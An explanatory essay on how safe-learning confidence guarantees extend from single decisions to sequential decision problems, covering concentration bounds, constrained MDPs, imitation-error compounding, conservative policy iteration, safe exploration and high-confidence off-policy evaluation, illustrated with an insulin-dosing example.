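# Extending safe learning guarantees from single decisions to sequential decision problems

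## What a guarantee for one decision says, and what a sequence changes

Safe learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems that must keep harm within a limit, or maintain a minimum level of performance, while they learn from data how to act. Its main product is the probabilistic guarantee, a proof that, under certain assumptions, the system does no worse than a stated limit with probability at least 1−δ. Here δ is the chance of failure that the user accepts, often 5% or 1%, and 1−δ is the confidence. Such guarantees are simplest when decisions do not affect one another, as when a website picks a news article for each visitor. In robotics, driving and much of medicine, each action affects the situation in which the next is taken. A proof for single decisions then covers the whole sequence only with extra assumptions, more data or a weaker conclusion.

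Insulin dosing is a convenient example because it can be treated as a single decision or as a sequence of decisions. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals to lower their blood glucose. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, while too much can cause severe hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low glucose. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), which uses dosing as a test case for safe learning, reports that severe hypoglycaemia can triple a patient's five-year mortality rate. In *Personalized Dose Guidance using Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2022), an algorithm chooses one dose per meal, and the threshold for dangerously low glucose is 70 mg/dl.

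A dosing system could have two versions, one that treats each patient once and one that treats the same patient every day. The first version, which researchers call a contextual bandit, reads the patient's glucose level and planned meal, chooses a dose, and receives a score between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). Both versions need a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each possible dose for each state of the patient.

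### A lower bound from independent patients

Suppose a hospital fixes a policy and tries it on n patients drawn independently from the population it will later serve. Their scores X₁, …, Xₙ have an average X̄. The hospital wants to know μ, the average score over the whole population, but X̄ may be higher than μ by chance, making the policy look better than it is.

Hoeffding's inequality, which Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits that luck. In the form that MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives, independent variables Xᵢ that lie between aᵢ and bᵢ have a sum Sₙ with

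Pr(Sₙ − E[Sₙ] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t² / Σ(bᵢ − aᵢ)²).

Scores between 0 and 1 make every range equal to 1, so the denominator is n. Writing t = nε turns the statement into one about averages: the sample average exceeds the true mean by ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the guarantee. With probability at least 1−δ,

μ ≥ X̄ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Say the average score is 0.80 and δ is 0.05. With 100 patients the lower bound is 0.678, with 1,000 it is 0.761, and with 10,000 it is 0.788. If the policy now in use has a known mean of 0.75, a trial on 1,000 patients certifies the new policy as better and a trial on 100 does not. Halving the margin takes four times as many patients. Confidence is cheaper, because δ enters only through a logarithm: going from 95% to 99.9% with 1,000 patients widens the margin from 0.039 to 0.059. (In this example that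 is still enough to lose the certificate.)

The bound applies to the mean score across patients, so one patient in five could score zero even with a mean of 0.80. The 5% is the maximum probability that the random draw of trial patients produces a bound above the true mean. The hospital cannot tell from the data whether this has happened. The calculation also assumes that the hospital chose the policy before looking at the scores.

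Hoeffding's inequality gives a loose bound for rare harms. If a trial records no cases of a harm, using the inequality to show that the true rate is below 0.1% would take about 1.5 million patients. A direct calculation requires far fewer. If the true rate were 0.1% or more, the probability that none of n patients is harmed would be at most 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 5% at about 3,000 patients.

### The same patient every day

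The standard model for the daily version is the Markov decision process (MDP). *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025), a survey of fixed-confidence guarantees, describes the parts of an MDP, using a patient as one example. On each day t, the system observes a state sₜ, such as vital signs, takes an action aₜ, and receives a reward rₜ. The patient then moves to a new state with a probability that depends on the current state and action. The number of decisions in one run is the horizon, T. The record of one run, s₁, a₁, r₁, …, s_T, a_T, r_T, is a trajectory.

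Hoeffding's inequality still applies to sequences if each whole trajectory is treated as one outcome. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) adds up the rewards of a trajectory and rescales the total to lie between 0 and 1. If n independent patients each complete a course under the same policy, their n totals are independent, and the bound above applies unchanged. The days within a course do not count separately, so a thousand patients treated for 30 days supply 1,000 independent outcomes, and the other 29,000 patient-days do not narrow this margin.

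The mathematics of averages therefore still applies to a sequence, but evidence about individual doses does not by itself show that a whole course is safe. This is because risk accumulates from day to day, the system's own doses change the states it encounters, records contain few examples of any particular course, and some harm is permanent.

### How risk accumulates

Let pₜ be the chance of a severe low on day t, given that none has happened before. The chain rule of probability then gives

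Pr(no failure in T days) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ⋯ (1 − p_T).

With pₜ = 0.1% every day, the probability that a patient remains unharmed is 99.0% after 10 days, 90.5% after 100 days, and 36.8% after 1,000 days. A policy that looks excellent when each dose is judged separately therefore harms nearly two in three patients over 1,000 days.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) note in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that the formula does not require the days to be independent, because each pₜ is conditional and already includes the effects of earlier doses. Using the formula does require knowing these conditional rates, and a hospital that has only given single doses has measured only p₁. Suppose a tenth of its patients are frail and face a 1% risk each day, while the rest face none. Then p₁ is again 0.1%, but about 90% of patients finish 1,000 days unharmed, because nearly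 all the harm falls on the frail. The same p₁ is compatible with 37% of patients finishing unharmed, with 90%, or with far fewer if the doses gradually weaken everyone.

Measurements on AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, show both the basic pattern and exceptions to it. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant failure rate per unit of task length fitted data from the research organisation METR about as well as METR's own curve. Under that model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, and an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of some length reaches 99% only on tasks about one seventieth as long. Ord offers the model as a baseline for one set of tasks, and other data depart from it. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models over 23,392 attempts. Their partial-credit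 score fell from 0.90 on short software tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. In the synthetic tasks of *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026), accuracy per step dropped from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, so the conditional failure rate rose during the run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) points out that language models sometimes correct their own mistakes, which the constant-rate model leaves out.

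When nobody knows the conditional rates, the union bound (also called Boole's inequality) gives a cruder limit:

Pr(failure on at least one day) ≤ Pr(failure on day 1) + ⋯ + Pr(failure on day T).

The bound doesn't require independence either. If failures on different days tend to affect the same patients, the sum counts those patients more than once, so it can only be too high. Keeping each day's risk to at most δ/T therefore keeps the risk of the whole course to at most δ. For δ = 5% and T = 1,000, the daily limit is 0.005%. The bound is tight when risks are small; with a constant conditional rate of 0.005% a day, the exact risk over the course is 4.9%. At 0.1% a day, the bound over 1,000 days is 100%, which is useless.

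Researchers divide δ by T for two purposes, which increase the data needed by very different amounts. The first is to make many statistical statements hold at once. A hospital that wants 1,000 daily lower bounds on mean scores to all be correct with 95% confidence computes each at confidence 1 − 0.05/1,000. With 1,000 patients, the margin grows only from 0.039 to 0.070, because it depends on δ through a logarithm. The second purpose is to make harm rarer. Showing that the rate of harm for a single day is at most 0.005% takes about 60,000 patients without an event, compared with 3,000 for 0.1%. The number of patients needed grows in proportion to the horizon, whichever inequality is used.

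### How actions change the states

Suppose the system learns by imitation, from records of a physician's doses, and disagrees with the physician in a fraction ε of the states in those records. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this error rate is a poor guide to performance in daily use. One wrong dose can put the patient in a state that never arose under the physician's treatment. The records don't show what to do there, so the system may go on making errors on every remaining day. If treatment lasts T days and each day's loss is between 0 and 1, the first mistake can happen on any of the T days and add to the loss for up to T days, so the total extra loss can reach T²ε. For ε = 0.1%, this is at most 10 over 100 days. Over 1,000 days the bound is 1,000, which is the largest loss possible,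 so it guarantees nothing. Ross and Bagnell had proved the bound earlier, and in some problems the extra loss does grow with the square of T.

The extra cost depends on whether one can recover from a mistake. Let u be the most that a single wrong dose can add to the total cost if the physician takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues show that the extra cost is then at most uTε, provided ε now measures errors in the states that the learner's own doses produce. If the physician can always stabilise the patient within a couple of days, u is around 2, and the bound for 1,000 days falls from 1,000 to 2.

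Measuring errors in the states a learner reaches requires letting it act. DAgger, the algorithm Ross and colleagues propose, does this in rounds. In each round, the current policy runs, the expert labels the states it reached with the right actions, and the learner retrains on everything collected so far. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on Super Mario Bros. and a car-racing game. With patients, the early rounds would let a partly trained policy choose some of the doses, which a safety guarantee should prevent.

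The quadratic growth is a worst case. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed plain imitation trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner for giving low probability to the expert's action. They proved that the number of demonstrations need not grow with the horizon, as long as neither the range of the total payoff nor the complexity of the set of policies grows with it.

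### Why records of whole courses are thin

A hospital would rather judge a new policy from existing records than try it out. The records come from a behaviour policy, such as the physicians' habits, and the new policy is called the evaluation policy. This is manageable for single doses. If the physicians gave the dose that the new policy recommends half of the time, half of the records bear directly on it. For a 20-day course with the same one-half chance of agreement each day, only about one record in a million agrees with the new policy throughout.

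Thomas and colleagues wrote in 2015 that researchers had solved the evaluation problem efficiently for bandits, but that for sequences it was "still an open question". Reweighting the recorded courses helps, but each weight is a product of one factor per decision, so the weights can become extremely uneven. How well this works depends on coverage, the extent to which the data contain the states and actions that the new policy would visit. According to Steier's survey, if the records miss part of what the new policy does, consistent improvement is impossible without further assumptions, however simple the problem is otherwise.

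### Why some errors are final

Most theory of learning by trial measures regret, the performance lost while learning compared with a reference policy, and counts a learner as successful if its average regret per step goes to zero. A learner can meet this standard and still keep causing serious failures. For example, a learner that causes 1,000 severe lows in a million doses has an average failure rate of 0.1%. If the number of failures grows only with the square root of the number of doses, that rate goes to zero even though the total number of severe lows keeps growing.

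Plaut and colleagues note that this is acceptable under the usual assumption of algorithms for sequential problems, that either no action has irreversible effects or the learner starts afresh with each run. In the dosing example, a new patient gives the algorithm a fresh start, but a patient it has already harmed does not get one. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total chance of catastrophe, rather than the average, to go to zero, counting any catastrophe during learning. Trial and error alone cannot guarantee this, because an untried action may be the best one or a fatal one, and the learner can find out only by taking it.

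### What "safe" can mean

Proofs that an algorithm is safe use different definitions of safety. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) distinguishes seven formal constraints, several of them closely related. It writes the problems as constrained MDPs, in which a cost signal c, separate from the reward, records harm. The table lists three of the main meanings of safety and a fourth, considered by Thomas and colleagues, that compares a policy with a baseline (the policy already in use). It breaks each one down by when the guarantee applies.

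| Meaning of "safe" | Condition on the policy | If it binds the final policy only | If it binds every policy used while learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost under a limit | E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d | After training, courses contain at most d severe lows on average | The average stays under d for trial patients too |
| No violation in a run | Pr(any unsafe state in the run) ≤ δ | A future patient finishes the course unharmed with probability at least 1−δ | Each trial patient has the same protection |
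| No violation at any step | c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ limit at every t, with probability 1 | The finished system never crosses the limit | The system never crosses it, from the first dose on |
| No worse than a baseline | Expected return at least the baseline's, at confidence 1−δ | The hospital switches only once the lower bound beats current practice | Every interim policy also matches current practice |

Some of these conditions imply others. If the cost is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, the expected total cost is the expected number of visits to unsafe states. By the union bound, the chance of at least one such visit is no greater than this number. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this by assigning a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to an unsafe state and −δ/(T+1) to a safe one, so the total over the T+1 states of a run is the number of unsafe states minus δ. If a policy's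 expected total cost is zero or less, its chance of any violation is therefore at most δ.

Limiting the expected number of violations to 0.05 also limits the chance of any violation to 5%, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose that under some policy 2% of patients have severe lows, and each of those patients has ten. The chance of a violation is 2%, which is under the 5% limit, but the expected count is 0.2, which violates the cost constraint. Wachi and colleagues call such a constraint a conservative approximation because it admits only safe policies but also excludes some safe ones. A looser limit, such as an average of one severe low per course, would allow every patient to have one.

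Safety during training, the right-hand column, is harder to guarantee. In the list of algorithms that Wachi and colleagues compiled, many of the best-known methods for expected cost have no safety guarantee, and several others have one only after training has converged. The guarantees that hold during training are mostly for methods with limits on each step. Methods that learn purely from stored records are trivially safe during training because they expose nobody to risk while they learn. Their difficulty is whether the records cover the relevant situations and actions. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has the strictest requirement, that constraints hold with probability 1 even during training. Wachi and colleagues warn that stricter constraints usually mean lower reward.

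Learning also lengthens the sequence over which risk accumulates. If the hospital wants a 95% chance that no patient comes to harm while the system learns from K = 200 patients over T = 1,000 days each, the union bound allows each dose a 0.05/(KT) chance of causing harm, or one in four million. Checking a rate that low by direct trial would take about 12 million doses without harm, 60 times the number in the whole learning phase. The evidence must therefore come from another source, such as a trusted baseline, a model of how the patient responds, or a supervisor who can say what to do.

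## Before 2015: limits on average cost and the first proofs of safe exploration

A hospital with a complete model of how patients respond to insulin could compute a safe policy without trying it on anyone. The standard framework for this calculation is the constrained MDP (CMDP), the subject of a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. It combines the limit d on expected total cost with the aim of earning as much reward as possible:

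maximise E[Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d.

In the dosing example, c counts severe lows and d is the average number allowed per patient.

In a CMDP, the user sets the limit on harm directly. A simpler approach would be to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever harm occurs, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods*, point out that there is no straightforward relation between the size of a penalty and the resulting probability of harm, and that a heavy penalty can produce a policy that is safe only because it never does the task.

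When the transition probabilities are known, a computer can solve a CMDP efficiently by linear programming. An early workshop version of Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* sets out the method. Let n(s, a) be the expected number of times in a run that the policy takes action a in state s. The expected reward is then Σ n(s, a) r(s, a) and the expected cost is Σ n(s, a) c(s, a), both linear in n. The only other requirement is that visits to each state balance:

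Σₐ n(s, a) = ρ(s) + Σ n(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′),

where ρ(s) is the probability of starting in s and the last sum covers every state and action that can lead there. The solution gives the policy, which takes action a in state s with probability n(s, a) / Σₐ n(s, a).

The method is fast because it works only with averages, but this also means it can't control how harm is distributed across patients. Suppose the limit d is an average of 25 severe lows per patient over a 1,000-day course. A policy meets this limit if every patient has 25 severe lows, but also if 95% of patients have none and the other 5% have 500 each.

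### From an average cost to the chance of harm

Markov's inequality shows when a limit on the average is also a useful limit on the chance of harm. For any total cost C that cannot be negative,

Pr(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C] / k.

Runs with a cost of k or more contribute at least k·Pr(C ≥ k) to the average cost, so Pr(C ≥ k) is at most the average divided by k. If C counts violations, setting k = 1 gives the same limit on the chance of any violation as the union bound did. For example, an expected count of 0.05 limits that chance to 5%. An expected count of 25 gives a bound of 25, which is useless because a probability is never more than 1. It still limits extreme outcomes, since at most a quarter of patients can have 100 or more severe lows.

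Paternain and colleagues later proved a more general version for policies that must keep the state inside a safe set throughout a run. They start from the probability that the state is safe, averaged over the times in the run. If the whole run is safe with probability 1−δ, this average is at least 1−δ, but an average of 1−δ does not guarantee that the whole run is safe with probability 1−δ. With 1,000 daily states and δ = 5%, an average of 95% would still allow 50 unsafe days per patient.

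The lemma that closes this gap gives each time t a positive weight μₜ, with weights that never increase over time. Suppose the weighted sum of the probabilities of being unsafe is at most μₖδ:

Σ μₜ Pr(unsafe at t) ≤ μₖδ.

Every weight up to time k is at least μₖ, so dividing by μₖ shows that the unweighted probabilities up to time k add up to at most δ. By the union bound, the chance of any violation by time k is then at most δ.

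With equal weights, the lemma covers the whole run and gives the familiar condition that the average risk per state is at most δ/(T+1). For 1,000 states and δ = 5%, that limit is 0.005%. To guarantee that some policy can meet this condition, Paternain and colleagues assume that a policy exists whose risk over the whole run is at most δ/(T+1), which in this example is a thousandth of the risk the user was willing to accept.

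Many algorithms instead discount costs, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1. The lemma's guarantee then covers the run only up to a chosen time k, and the limit on the discounted count of violations is δγᵏ. For k = 1,000 and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.018 if γ is 0.999 and about 0.000002 if γ is 0.99. The limit has to be this small because a violation on day 1,000 adds very little to a heavily discounted total.

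All of this concerns a policy that already meets the constraint. A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate its expected cost from experience, and may exceed the limit while doing so.

### Improving a policy in small steps

Without a model, the hospital can start from its current policy and change it gradually. In *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, Kakade and Langford (2002) proved that one such method, conservative policy iteration, improves its measure of performance with every update, at confidence 1−δ. They discount rewards, so roughly the next 1/(1−γ) steps matter, or 100 steps for γ = 0.99. They also scale a policy's value, η, to lie between 0 and the largest possible reward, which is 1 in the examples here.

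Their method is a cautious form of policy iteration. Ordinary policy iteration estimates the long-run value of the current policy and then switches, in every state, to the action that looks best. The new policy is never worse if the estimates are exact, but if they are wrong by up to ε, its value can fall by as much as 2γε/(1−γ). For γ = 0.99, an error of only 0.005 allows a fall of 0.99, almost the whole range of possible values.

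Kakade and Langford analyse such changes with an identity now known as the performance-difference lemma. Let the advantage A(s, a) be the gain from taking action a once in state s and then returning to the old policy π, compared with following π from the start. For any new policy π′,

η(π′) − η(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1−γ),

where the average is over the states and actions that occur under π′, discounted by time. To see why, follow the new policy through a run. The advantage at each step is the reward received plus the change in the old policy's predicted value. When these are added up, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the new policy's total reward minus the value of the old policy at the start.

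The identity is exact, but the hospital's data come from the states that the old policy visits. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Iteration*, note that using it directly is very expensive, because each candidate policy would need its own estimate of the states it reaches. Kakade and Langford avoid this by changing the policy so little that the states stay nearly the same. Their update is a mixture,

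π_new = (1−α)π + απ′,

which follows the proposed policy π′ with a small probability α at each step and otherwise acts as before. Let 𝔸 be the average advantage of π′ in the states that the old policy visits, and let ε now be the largest average advantage or disadvantage of π′ in any single state. They prove that

η(π_new) − η(π) ≥ (α / (1−γ)) · (𝔸 − 2αγε / (1 − γ(1−α))).

The probability that the system has followed only the old policy up to step t is (1−α)ᵗ, and in those runs the states have exactly their old distribution. The subtracted term accounts for the remaining runs. For small α, the gain is proportional to α and the possible loss to α², so a small enough α always improves the policy if 𝔸 is positive. Choosing α = (1−γ)𝔸/4 guarantees an improvement of at least 𝔸²/8. For γ = 0.99 and 𝔸 = 0.1, the new policy follows the proposal on average once in 4,000 decisions, and the guaranteed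 improvement is 0.00125.

Checking that 𝔸 is positive takes a lot of data. Kakade and Langford use Hoeffding's inequality for each check and the union bound over at most 72/ε² updates, where ε here is the tolerance at which the algorithm stops. With two possible actions, a tolerance of 0.1 and δ = 5%, their inequality requires about 360,000 runs before each of up to 7,200 updates. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, 2015) tried the method on a small gridworld, a test problem in which an agent moves between squares. To change the policy even once, the method needed more trajectories than their plots covered. They add that Kakade and Langford meant the analysis to show how the method scales to larger problems, not to guarantee safety in practice.

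Other features of the proof limit its use with patients. The algorithm must be able to start runs from a chosen spread of states, which Kakade and Langford call a much stronger assumption than having only "irreversible" experience. The guaranteed improvement is an average over those starting states, and they acknowledge that performance from the real starting states may not improve at every update. To estimate 𝔸, the algorithm also chooses one action in each run uniformly at random, so in the dosing example, hundreds of thousands of patients would each get a random dose to certify one small change.

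Metelli and colleagues derived tighter bounds that allow larger steps and faster improvement. One of their algorithms uses a different mixing probability in each state, so it can change the policy more in states where the evidence is better. They tested their methods on small problems, including simplified Blackjack. Large problems need function approximation, in which a model such as a neural network estimates values, replacing a table with an entry for every state. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) reports that neither conservative nor safe policy iteration had a version that guaranteed improvement at each step under function approximation.

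### How imitation errors compound

A learner that copies a trusted physician has a good policy to follow from the start, but it too is judged in states that differ from those in its data. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the T²ε bound mentioned earlier, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* gives a short version of the argument. Suppose the learner makes its first error on day t with probability εₜ, and from then on is lost, losing 1 on every remaining day including that one. The expected loss is

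Tε₁ + (T−1)ε₂ + ⋯ + ε_T ≤ T(ε₁ + ⋯ + ε_T) = T²ε,

where ε is the average of the daily error probabilities.

With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the expected loss would be Tε = 0.1 if errors had no effect on later states. If errors are equally likely on every day and the learner never recovers from one, the expected loss is about 5. It reaches the bound of 10 when all the error probability falls on the first day, because one run in ten then goes wrong immediately and loses all 100 days. These learners all have the same average error rate on the physician's records.

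The gap between a learner's accuracy on held-out data and its performance when it acts also appears in practice. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes this gap as often dramatic, traces its first observation to work by Pomerleau in 1989, and cites several self-driving studies from 2017 to 2019 that encountered it again.

As a remedy, Ross and Bagnell propose two algorithms that change the policy gradually, similar to Kakade and Langford's small steps. Both algorithms start by executing the expert's policy and turn it into the learned one over several rounds of interaction. Ross and Bagnell tested them on the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human expert, and on Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert.

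DAgger, described above, came out of the same line of work. Its bound on the learner's extra cost follows from the performance-difference lemma, with the physician as the old policy and the learner as the new one. The extra cost is the sum, over T days, of what each of the learner's doses adds if the physician takes over the next day, averaged over the states that the learner reaches. A correct dose adds nothing, and a wrong one adds at most some amount u. If the learner errs in a fraction ε of those states, the total is at most uTε.

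With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 2, the bound is 0.2 instead of 10. If a mistake can never be corrected, u can be as large as 100 and the bound returns to 10. DAgger therefore helps when the expert can recover from mistakes.

Foster, Block and Misra show when plain imitation avoids the horizon penalty. Suppose the physician always gives the same dose in the same state, and the total payoff of a course lies between 0 and R. The learner's loss is then at most R times the probability that it departs from the physician's choices at any point in the course. A daily error rate of ε only guarantees that this probability is at most Tε. If R also grows in proportion to T, the bound on the loss again grows as T²ε.

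Foster and colleagues directly limit the probability of departing from the physician's decisions over the whole course. For a learner that uses the logarithmic loss to choose among N policies, given n recorded courses, this limit is of the order of ln(N/δ)/n at confidence 1−δ. It does not depend on the horizon T, essentially because longer courses contain more examples of the physician's decisions. This holds when the learner uses the same rule every day. If it uses a separate rule for each day, it has far more policies to choose from, and ln N grows in proportion to T. The loss bound also depends on how the payoff is defined. If a course earns a single point for success, R stays at 1, but if it earns up to one point a day, R equals T and the bound grows linearly with T. In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the gap between learner and expert did not widen with the horizon, and on an Atari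 game it narrowed slightly.

### Safety as the ability to return

None of these methods shows how a system can explore an unfamiliar environment without getting trapped. Most exploration algorithms of the time assumed ergodicity, which means that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the system cannot get trapped. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that physical systems rarely have this property. For example, a robot helicopter learning to fly cannot recover by itself from a crash.

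They therefore define safety as a high probability of being able to return. The explorer begins in a home state and has a belief, a probability distribution over the ways its environment might work. At a random time someone recalls it, and it switches to a return policy. An exploration policy is safe at level 1−δ if there is a return policy for which

Pr(the explorer gets back to the home state) ≥ 1−δ.

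The probability covers both chance events and uncertainty about the environment. (Moldovan and Abbeel write δ for the safety level itself, so their δ = 0.98 corresponds to 1−δ = 98% here.)

Some simpler definitions of safety fail. A list of safe states and actions is not enough, because an action may be acceptable once and fatal if repeated. Requiring a way home in every possible environment is not enough either, because the explorer may not know which route leads home and may take the wrong one. The explorer also cannot rely on average transition probabilities to plan. Suppose a gap is either permanently open or permanently blocked, with equal odds. In the average model, each attempt to cross has a 50% chance of success, so the explorer will almost certainly get across if it keeps trying, but in the real environment it has a 50% chance of being stuck however often it tries.

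Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any policy is safe in their sense is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof translates 3SAT, a standard logic problem, into an exploration problem. In 3SAT, the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. In the translation, each assignment is a possible environment, and the explorer can return home only if the assignment satisfies every condition. Deciding whether the explorer has any chance of returning therefore requires solving the 3SAT problem.

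Their approximation replaces the belief with its average model and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. If a move is possible with probability q, the penalty is 2q(1−q), which is zero when the outcome is certain and largest at q = 0.5. They prove that the chance of return computed this way is never higher than the true chance. The algorithm first finds the return policy with the highest penalised chance of return from each state. It then maximises exploration subject to a limit on the average of those chances, which is a CMDP that linear programming can solve. Because the constrained quantity is a probability of return, limiting the average cost directly limits the chance of harm. In their terrain experiments, the penalty was twice as large as necessary, so the algorithm ruled out some moves that met the required level of safety.

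The first tests used grids of squares with random heights from 1 to 5. The explorer could descend any drop but climb only one level at a time, and it could see only neighbouring squares. A standard exploration algorithm, adapted to this setting, often jumped into pits and got stuck. The safe version explored a larger share of the grids because it remained able to move.

The other test simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using terrain data from orbit. Instructions from Earth take 16.6 minutes to arrive, so a rover has to determine on its own whether it can climb back out of a crater. The simulated rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. Moldovan and Abbeel measured exploration by how much the entropy, or uncertainty about the terrain, fell over 15,000 steps.

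| Required chance of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The rover with no safety requirement soon got stuck in a crater and learned the least. A rover that applied the 98% requirement to the average model, without the penalty, did equally badly. The method could not find a plan when the safety requirement was 100%. These results come from a single simulated area, but they show that a safety constraint can make exploration more productive when mistakes are permanent.

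The guarantee covers each plan separately, because the algorithm makes a new plan after every step and treats the current state as the new home. Risk can therefore build up over time. If 100 successive plans each carried a real 2% risk of being trapped, the chance of avoiding a trap would be only 13%. The guarantee also depends on the initial belief. If the explorer starts out almost certain that a steep crater wall is climbable, it may calculate a high chance of return from a place it can never leave. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) later combined a similar return condition with a method that needs less computation.

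The ability to return to an earlier state also does not rule out harm. In a model that tracks only blood glucose, a patient who recovers from a severe low has returned to the earlier state, even if the episode caused lasting injury. The condition rules out such injuries only if the model's state includes them.

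## 2015: certifying a new policy from recorded trajectories

For single decisions, researchers already had a good way to judge a new policy from existing records. In *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2011), Li, Chu, Langford and Wang judged new recommendation rules from the logs of a website that had shown random articles. They kept only the visits in which the new rule would have chosen the article the site had shown. The click rate on those visits estimates the new rule's click rate.

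In 2015, Thomas and colleagues still described sequential problems as open. Researchers could estimate the performance of a new policy (the evaluation policy) from trajectories recorded under another (the behaviour policy), but without a confidence bound. Thomas and colleagues proposed high-confidence off-policy evaluation, which uses those trajectories to compute a lower bound on the evaluation policy's expected return before anyone has run it. The bound is correct with probability at least 1−δ.

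### Reweighting the records

The method uses importance sampling, which also works when the behaviour policy favours some actions over others. Each record gets an importance weight, which is the evaluation policy's probability of taking the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's probability of taking it.

Suppose that, for patients in a certain state, physicians give a low dose 80% of the time and a high dose 20% of the time, and the new policy would do the reverse. Records of low doses then have a weight of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and records of high doses have a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If low doses score 0.6 on average and high doses 0.9, the physicians' average is 0.66. The average of the weighted scores is

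0.8 × 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.9 = 0.84,

which is exactly what the new policy would earn.

For a whole course of treatment, the weight is the product of the daily ratios. If R(τ) is the total reward of trajectory τ, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, its importance-weighted return is

R(τ) × [π_e(a₁|s₁) / π_b(a₁|s₁)] × ⋯ × [π_e(a_T|s_T) / π_b(a_T|s_T)],

where π_e is the evaluation policy and π_b the behaviour policy. The probability of a trajectory also depends on how the patient responds to each dose. Those response probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the hospital needs no model of the patient.

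The weighted return is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible trajectories equals the evaluation policy's expected return. The behaviour policy produces trajectory τ with probability Pr_b(τ), and the weight is Pr_e(τ)/Pr_b(τ). Their product is Pr_e(τ), the probability of τ under the evaluation policy.

The calculation needs the probability that the behaviour policy would choose each recorded action. Software can log these probabilities, but physicians do not record how likely they were to choose a particular dose. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) warn in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* that estimating the probabilities from data may introduce bias and lead to more safety violations.

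Gaps in coverage are less serious. If the new policy would sometimes give a dose that the physicians never gave, the records don't include those courses of treatment, so the weighted average leaves them out. Because returns are never negative, the omission can only make the estimate too low on average. A lower bound computed from the estimate is still valid, but it may be too low to certify a good policy.

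### Why a few records dominate

The weights of long sequences are very uneven. In the example above, a patient who received the high dose on all 20 days would have a weight of 4²⁰, or about a trillion. A typical patient, with 16 low doses and 4 high ones, would have a weight of about 0.00000006. The average weight is still 1, because extremely rare records with enormous weights offset the tiny weights of the rest.

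This makes the simple guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality loose. For n scores between 0 and b, the margin is b√(ln(1/δ)/2n), so it grows in proportion to the largest possible score, even if no score ever comes close to it.

Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality is an alternative that depends mainly on the sample variance. The maximum b still appears, but in a term that shrinks like 1/n, whereas Hoeffding's margin shrinks only like 1/√n. With b in the billions, even that term is too large for the bound to be useful at any realistic sample size.

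Thomas and colleagues solve this by replacing every weighted return above a threshold c with c. The largest possible value is then c, which the user controls. Capping the returns this way can only lower their average, so any lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one.

Their theorem applies to independent, non-negative, bounded variables X₁, …, Xₙ, each with a mean of at most μ. In the version with a single cap c > 0, fixed in advance, let Yᵢ be the smaller of Xᵢ and c, and let Ȳ and V be the sample mean and sample variance of the Yᵢ. Then, with probability at least 1−δ,

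μ ≥ Ȳ − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n−1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n).

The proof divides each Yᵢ by c to scale it to between 0 and 1, then applies the empirical Bernstein inequality. The full theorem allows a different cap for each trajectory, and the trajectories may come from several behaviour policies.

A high cap makes the middle term large, and a low cap removes too much of the true average. The theorem requires a cap that does not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues choose c from one twentieth of the trajectories and compute the bound from the rest.

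### Tests on a simulated car and simulated advertising

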